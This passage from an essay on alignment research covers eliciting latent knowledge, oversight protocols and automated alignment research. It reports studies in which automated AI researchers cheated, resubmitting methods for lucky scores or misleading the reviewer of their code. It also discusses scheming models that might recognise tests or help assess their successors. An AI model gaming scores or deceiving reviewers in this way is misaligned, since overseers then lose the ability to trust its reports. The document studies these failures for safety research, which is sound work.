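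The SmartVault's owner might try something similar by telling the reporter, throughout training, to answer as someone watching the footage would. The instruction accounts for the owner's labelling mistakes, so training on them pushes the reporter less towards becoming a human simulator in general. In the earlier calculation with 10,000 labels, this might remove some of the 808-bit advantage that mistakes give the simulator, without correcting any labels. But once the owner removes the instruction, the answers depend on the reporter's default behaviour, which the labels haven't trained. We can't infer that default from the experiments on Spanish and insecure code. The owner also has to know which bad behaviour to name in the instruction.

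### What theory offers

The bias towards simplicity fits emergent misalignment, since "be malicious" is shorter than "be malicious, but only about code". But after the fact, it fits many other results almost as well, because what counts as simple depends on what the network already represents. For example, malicious behavior is simple for a model that already represents a malicious character.

Singular learning theory makes the idea more precise. For a learner that weighs up every possible setting of a network's parameters, it scores a solution roughly as

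F = nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss and λ measures the solution's complexity. A solution has a low λ if many nearby settings work almost as well. The learner strongly prefers the solution with the lowest F.

As an invented example, suppose the general and narrow policies fit 6,000 examples equally well, with λ at 40 and 50 respectively. The general policy's score is better by 10 × ln 6,000, or about 87. The narrow policy could make up for this if its average loss were lower by 87 ÷ 6,000, or about 0.0145. With more data, a smaller difference in loss would be enough, so data can eventually outweigh the bias toward the general policy.

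But this doesn't help with the SmartVault's two reporters, because their losses are equal. Only their difference in λ matters, and its effect grows slowly with n. More labels of the same kind would slightly strengthen the learner's existing bias toward one reporter.

Real training follows a path through the parameters and doesn't evaluate every setting, so it may not reach the solution with the lowest F. Researchers also measure λ on a network they have already trained, so to compare a direct translator with a human simulator, they would first need one of each.

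Researchers have used theory to make a few successful predictions on a small scale, such as Tan and colleagues' result with Alice and Bob. For weak-to-strong generalization, the main experiments came before the proofs.

### Forecasts made before the results

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, directly tested how well researchers can forecast the side effects of training a model to show a particular trait. They chose 24 traits, including power-seeking, cooperation and claiming to be sentient. They trained three open models to show one trait at a time, usually with 50 examples, and measured how the other 23 changed. They compared several methods of predicting these changes. A rank correlation of 1 means a method put the changes in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order had no relation to the right one.

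| Predictor of the side effects of fine-tuning | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Asking the same model to show the trait, without training it | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training the model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without seeing any results | About 0.35 at best |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Known correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
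| The model's forecast about itself | 0.24 |

People can forecast an unseen generalization better than chance, but the best forecasts come from running a similar experiment. By squared correlation, the other two models account for about half of the variation in the ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, accounts for about an eighth. Hunter and colleagues also gave Claude various theories to reason from, including simplicity bias, but none clearly improved its forecasts.

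A correlation of 0.58 is useful because asking a model to show a trait takes almost no effort. However, some of the success arose because much of the change happened whichever trait the researchers trained. In one model, that change was mostly a return towards its behaviour before it was trained as a chatbot.

Some of the side effects would have been hard to guess. Training the models to be cooperative made them more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology suggests. Training them to claim sentience increased their interest in self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, which is sensible but implies that prediction can't yet replace testing.

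Forecasting may be difficult even when the outcome is a single score. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked language models to predict how training runs would progress. Overall, their predictions were no more accurate than assuming the latest score would stay the same. When GPT-5.6 Sol also received a full description of the experiment, its errors grew by 27%.

None of these forecasts is about honesty on questions that people can't judge. Experiments on quirky models come closest to testing whether training produces a translator or a simulator, but the largest of those models had 12 billion parameters and dates from 2023. In a stronger test, researchers would train a capable current model on labels from judges they had fooled in known ways. They would predict beforehand which training method produces an honest reporter, then check the prediction on new deceptions that fool the judges.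 A correct prediction would be much better evidence for this research programme than another explanation of emergent misalignment.

### Whether biases change with scale

A forecast that succeeds for one model might not apply to the next, which is partly why ARC wanted a worst-case method. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it on chess, so researchers can't even assume that scale works in the same direction across tasks.

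Researchers who study existing models can reply that they can measure the effects of scale too. Mallen and colleagues found that probes recovered more of the truth from more capable models. Hunter and colleagues found that side effects in models with 9 billion and 120 billion parameters followed similar patterns, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. If a bias changes gradually with scale, developers can measure it at several model sizes, extend the trend, and check it again on each new model before relying on it.

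This reply is weaker if a new ability changes which policy is easiest to learn. If a model becomes very good at predicting people, human simulation could become easy to learn for the first time, and the trend from smaller models would do little to predict this. Developers could watch for that ability by testing how well a model predicts what people will say. They could also repeat the honesty tests on questions whose answers they have kept secret, though a scheming model might recognize the tests.

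The objection also applies to oversight protocols. A judge who does well against one generation of debaters may do badly against the next, so protocol designers also have to extrapolate from a trend, as Engels and colleagues did. Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy on any question with a known answer, but to measure a bias they also need training data that fits at least two policies and a later test that tells those policies apart.

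## What automated research changes about the choice

Researchers have to measure judges' accuracy and models' biases again for each new generation of models, and AI systems may soon do much of that work. If so, people need to finish only the parts of the two programmes that they need in order to trust the AI systems' research, and can leave the rest to those systems.

### The plan to delegate

Leike argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that it would be enough to build a system that helps people find better alignment techniques, rather than solve alignment once and for all. In 2023 OpenAI gave a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever four years to solve alignment for superintelligence this way. According to the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team would work out how to build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher of about human ability,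 then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) gives the most careful argument for automating this research. Building a safe system that does alignment research as well as top human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the safe research system, and would then have much faster help with the rest. Automation might work even if people could never have aligned a superintelligence on their own. They could still supervise the system by checking its research as it appears and intervening only when they find a problem.

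In the SmartVault example, people would have to supervise an automated research system well enough to trust the regularizer it finds, instead of finding one themselves that favours the direct translator in every possible predictor. This seems to favour protocols, because people need good supervision before they delegate anything, while the harder generalization problem can wait.

But early research systems may not need elaborate protocols either. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, now at Anthropic, expects that people will understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing, because alignment research is their own field. He reports that Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code and does most of the reading of model transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants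 and coding tools.

An early commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that choosing strategies because they look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. This is the same problem as the human simulator, except that the human is judging research papers instead of camera footage.

### Why research is hard to judge

Bowkis and colleagues developed this objection in May 2026. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, co-invented debate, so the doubts don't come only from critics of protocols. The group argues that even if the first research system isn't scheming, developers following the plan could still deploy a misaligned model by mistake.

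Under one plan, people and the current model study the next model and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developers deploy the new model, which then helps assess its successor. If they underestimate the probability, a scheming model could therefore help assess the next one.

To make the estimate, researchers have to decide how much they can infer from their tests about an advanced model. They can't safely give that model a real chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

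Scientists have often judged such things badly. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Physicists had time to correct their mistake, but developers who deploy a misaligned model may not have time to correct theirs.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, disagrees. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes his view that developers can fail many times and learn from it, because progress is smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. This is a good reply to fears about visible failures, but it is weaker against the failure Bowkis and colleagues describe, because developers can't learn from a failure they don't know about.

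Researchers also have to combine their results, which can go wrong even if every paper is correct. Suppose they start with a 50% chance that the next model is scheming. They then read ten papers, each with a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong and the papers reveal nothing. The chance of scheming is then

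0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

or about fifty times higher. (The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues use a similar case of ten papers with a shared assumption.)

They expect AI systems to make this worse. Copies of one model share their weights and training, so they are likely to share blind spots. AI systems also produce far more papers than people can review carefully, and these papers contain mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For instance, an AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Eventually the research may depend on arguments that nobody can follow.

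Leike suggests that models could replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch chance errors, but if every copy makes the same mistake, replication only makes the result look more reliable. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* made a similar point, adding that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. The reader also doubted that anyone could isolate and check the judgment calls, since a model makes dozens just in writing code and choosing what to plot.

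### New difficulties for both programmes

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train a model to make these judgments well, which are the two programmes in this dispute, oversight protocols and inductive-bias research. They find new problems with each.

Some people hope that reinforcement learning on more and more checkable tasks will eventually produce good research judgment. They can point out that models already write well, although good writing is hard to define. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognize good writing, so developers could train for it directly. The models' success at writing is therefore poor evidence about tasks that people judge badly. Training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests doesn't avoid the problem, since the training is only as good as the tests.

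Oversight protocols that split up a research question may leave parts that still require expert judgment, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

Recombining the parts is harder. Debate usually treats a claim as a deductive argument, whereas a safety estimate combines many probabilities that may all be wrong for the same reason. In the example with ten papers, a judge could correctly approve every paper and still arrive at an estimate of 0.1%. A debater might point out the theory the papers share, but the judge would still have to decide how much it matters. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols aren't suitable for evaluating overall safety estimates.

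One proposal is to have a model replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative studies. A second model would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and the first would score well if the predictions were accurate. Reviewers would then have fewer papers to check, with fewer hidden connections that they might miss.

Someone also has to decide what the research should test. A commenter on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues recalled that aircraft used to fly into the ground while their autopilots did what the specification required. Outside researchers had to explain how pilots misunderstood the automation. A protocol that checks research against a specification wouldn't reveal errors in the specification itself.

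These arguments weaken the case for leaving research on generalization until later. People can't reliably check a research system's judgments about experiments. Developers would have to rely on an assumption about how the system generalizes as soon as they delegated those judgments, well before they had a superhuman model to align.

### Automated work on weak-to-strong training

AI systems have already done some of the generalization research that the plan would leave until later. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better weak-to-strong training methods. The weak supervisor was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was a 4-billion-parameter one. The copies devised their own methods, ran experiments, shared results on a forum and received a performance gap recovered (PGR) score for each idea.

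Two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days, the automated researchers reached 0.97, with a combined 800 hours of work and a total cost of about $18,000.

The automated researchers' best method also worked on tasks they hadn't used in the search, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea this way and used a simple scoring method, so the failure isn't conclusive. Anthropic also notes that the automated researchers tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they had.

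Some of the automated researchers also cheated. On maths problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and instructed the student to choose that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the result. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries. It suggests that checking results, rather than coming up with ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

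Delegation was possible here because the experimenters had the right answers and could reduce success to one number. Anthropic hopes to use better weak-to-strong methods to train automated researchers to judge less clear-cut matters, such as the scope of a research project. In that case, generalization research would precede further delegation and make it possible, which reverses the order in the original plan.

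### Ten failures with good tests

Anthropic's larger study appeared in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten problems that public tests can measure:

- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards)
- prompt injection, or following instructions hidden in data
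- power-seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. Like PGR, the score was the share of a gap that the method closed, here the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each method was evaluated on three to five tests and scored zero unless it improved on all of them. The experimenters also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

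For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and usually reduced the bad behaviour in longer conversations with an AI auditor. When the agents optimized against only one test, the improvement didn't generalize, which suggests that varied tests matter when designing a training signal.

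Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years.

| | Automated researchers | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | 10 | 7 |
| Time | Up to 48 hours per problem | Up to 8 hours to develop an idea |
| Attempts | Roughly 150 scored methods to choose from | 30 ideas in all, with no chance to revise them |
| Cost per hour | About $4 per agent for running the model | $150 per person |

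In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed. Picking the best of many noisy scores also favours the agents. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average, compared with about 3 points for the best of four human ideas. This couldn't explain the 65-point difference on deception, but it could matter where the results were close. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven problems, where no human idea both improved the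 test scores and preserved the model's general abilities.

Thirty further runs that began from a human idea did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that people contributed more by choosing the problems and tests than by suggesting methods.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The trial resembles the plan in which each model helps align its successor, but Claude Sonnet 5 had optimized against the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements in their study would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

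Cheating was found in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method hoping to get a better score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their code. The reviewer and the model that later confirmed suspected cheating were also Claude Opus 4.8, so the true rate could be higher if they share the agents' blind spots.

The study by Chen and colleagues doesn't contradict the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which it cites. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public tests partly to avoid the difficulty that paper describes. They contrast these problems with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, which they consider hard to supervise.

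### What people can delegate first

Carlsmith recommends starting with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Automated researchers could then test oversight methods and study generalization, which would help people evaluate more conceptual work. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he adds that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, and that businesses will have their own reasons to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

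Both programmes include work of this kind, and both include questions that it can't settle:

| Research | Cheap check | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with AI judges | Accuracy on questions with known answers | Do people respond to debates in the same way? |
| Theory of protocols | A proof that others can verify | Do human judges meet its assumptions? |
| Weak-to-strong training | PGR | Does the method work where nobody knows the answers? |
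| Forecasts of a model's behaviour after training | Train the model and compare | Does the forecast hold for behaviour that people can't recognize? |

So delegation doesn't clearly favour either programme. Within each, it favours giving people's time to the right-hand column.

Suppose a project would take people 10 years, and AI systems can do the checkable part 50 times faster. If 95% is checkable, the project takes 0.5 + 9.5 ÷ 50, or about 0.7 years. If only half is checkable, it takes 5 + 5 ÷ 50, or 5.1 years. A person who spends a year on the checkable part now saves about a week later, while a year spent on the rest saves a full year. (These numbers are invented too, and the calculation assumes that the automated researchers arrive in time and that nobody needs the results sooner.)

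Leike says that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small share of his team's time, which suggests that automation could bring large gains. But that share will grow as AI systems take over everything else. Bowkis and colleagues would add that seemingly checkable work also involves a good deal of judgment.

### Where institutions put their effort

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, calls automated alignment research "a very good plan" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), but he doesn't think people can leave the hard problems to it. People will probably still be doing much of the research when those problems arrive. They may need to solve some of them before they can align the automated researcher. If they haven't worked on the problems themselves, they won't know what to ask for or how to judge the results. A race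 between developers may also leave too little time at the end.

Hubinger lists both programmes as necessary research. He wants oversight methods that can improve without access to correct answers, and a "generalization science" that can predict from a training setup whether a model will be aligned. He doesn't rank the two. In his view, developers haven't yet had to oversee systems too capable for people to understand, and they have seen training select misaligned behaviour only in forms that are easy to detect.

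He worries most that reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as running a business, could reward acquiring resources and power, and so produce models that pursue long-term goals and pretend to be aligned. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. Next, he wants to study the problem by deliberately creating models that have it, so that researchers have examples of misalignment they know how to measure.

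Anthropic has also worked on protocols. Leike reports that its scalable oversight research focused on hard tasks without clear criteria for a good part of 2025 and made little progress. His team's best guess is that the tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques have nothing to improve. If that is right, the team needs better test questions before it can tell whether the techniques work. Another recent Anthropic project is closer to the ELK problem. It trains models to report behaviours they learned in fine-tuning, and the method also works on models fine-tuned in very different ways.

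UK AISI's alignment team put protocols first in its May 2025 agenda, starting with scalable oversight as a way to train honest systems, supported by learning theory and experiments. It reasoned that honest systems could help with the rest of alignment research without sabotaging it. Because honest systems could still be wrong, it planned separate work on automated research. The team looks for gaps in arguments such as the debate safety case, turns them into well-defined problems and funds specialists from other fields to solve them. It thinks the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment.

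Google DeepMind's debate training experiments also belong to the protocol programme, although published experiments don't reveal how a company divides its staff.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. That is a reason to put more effort into protocols now, at least for models near human level. He expects many methods to start failing once models are far above that level.
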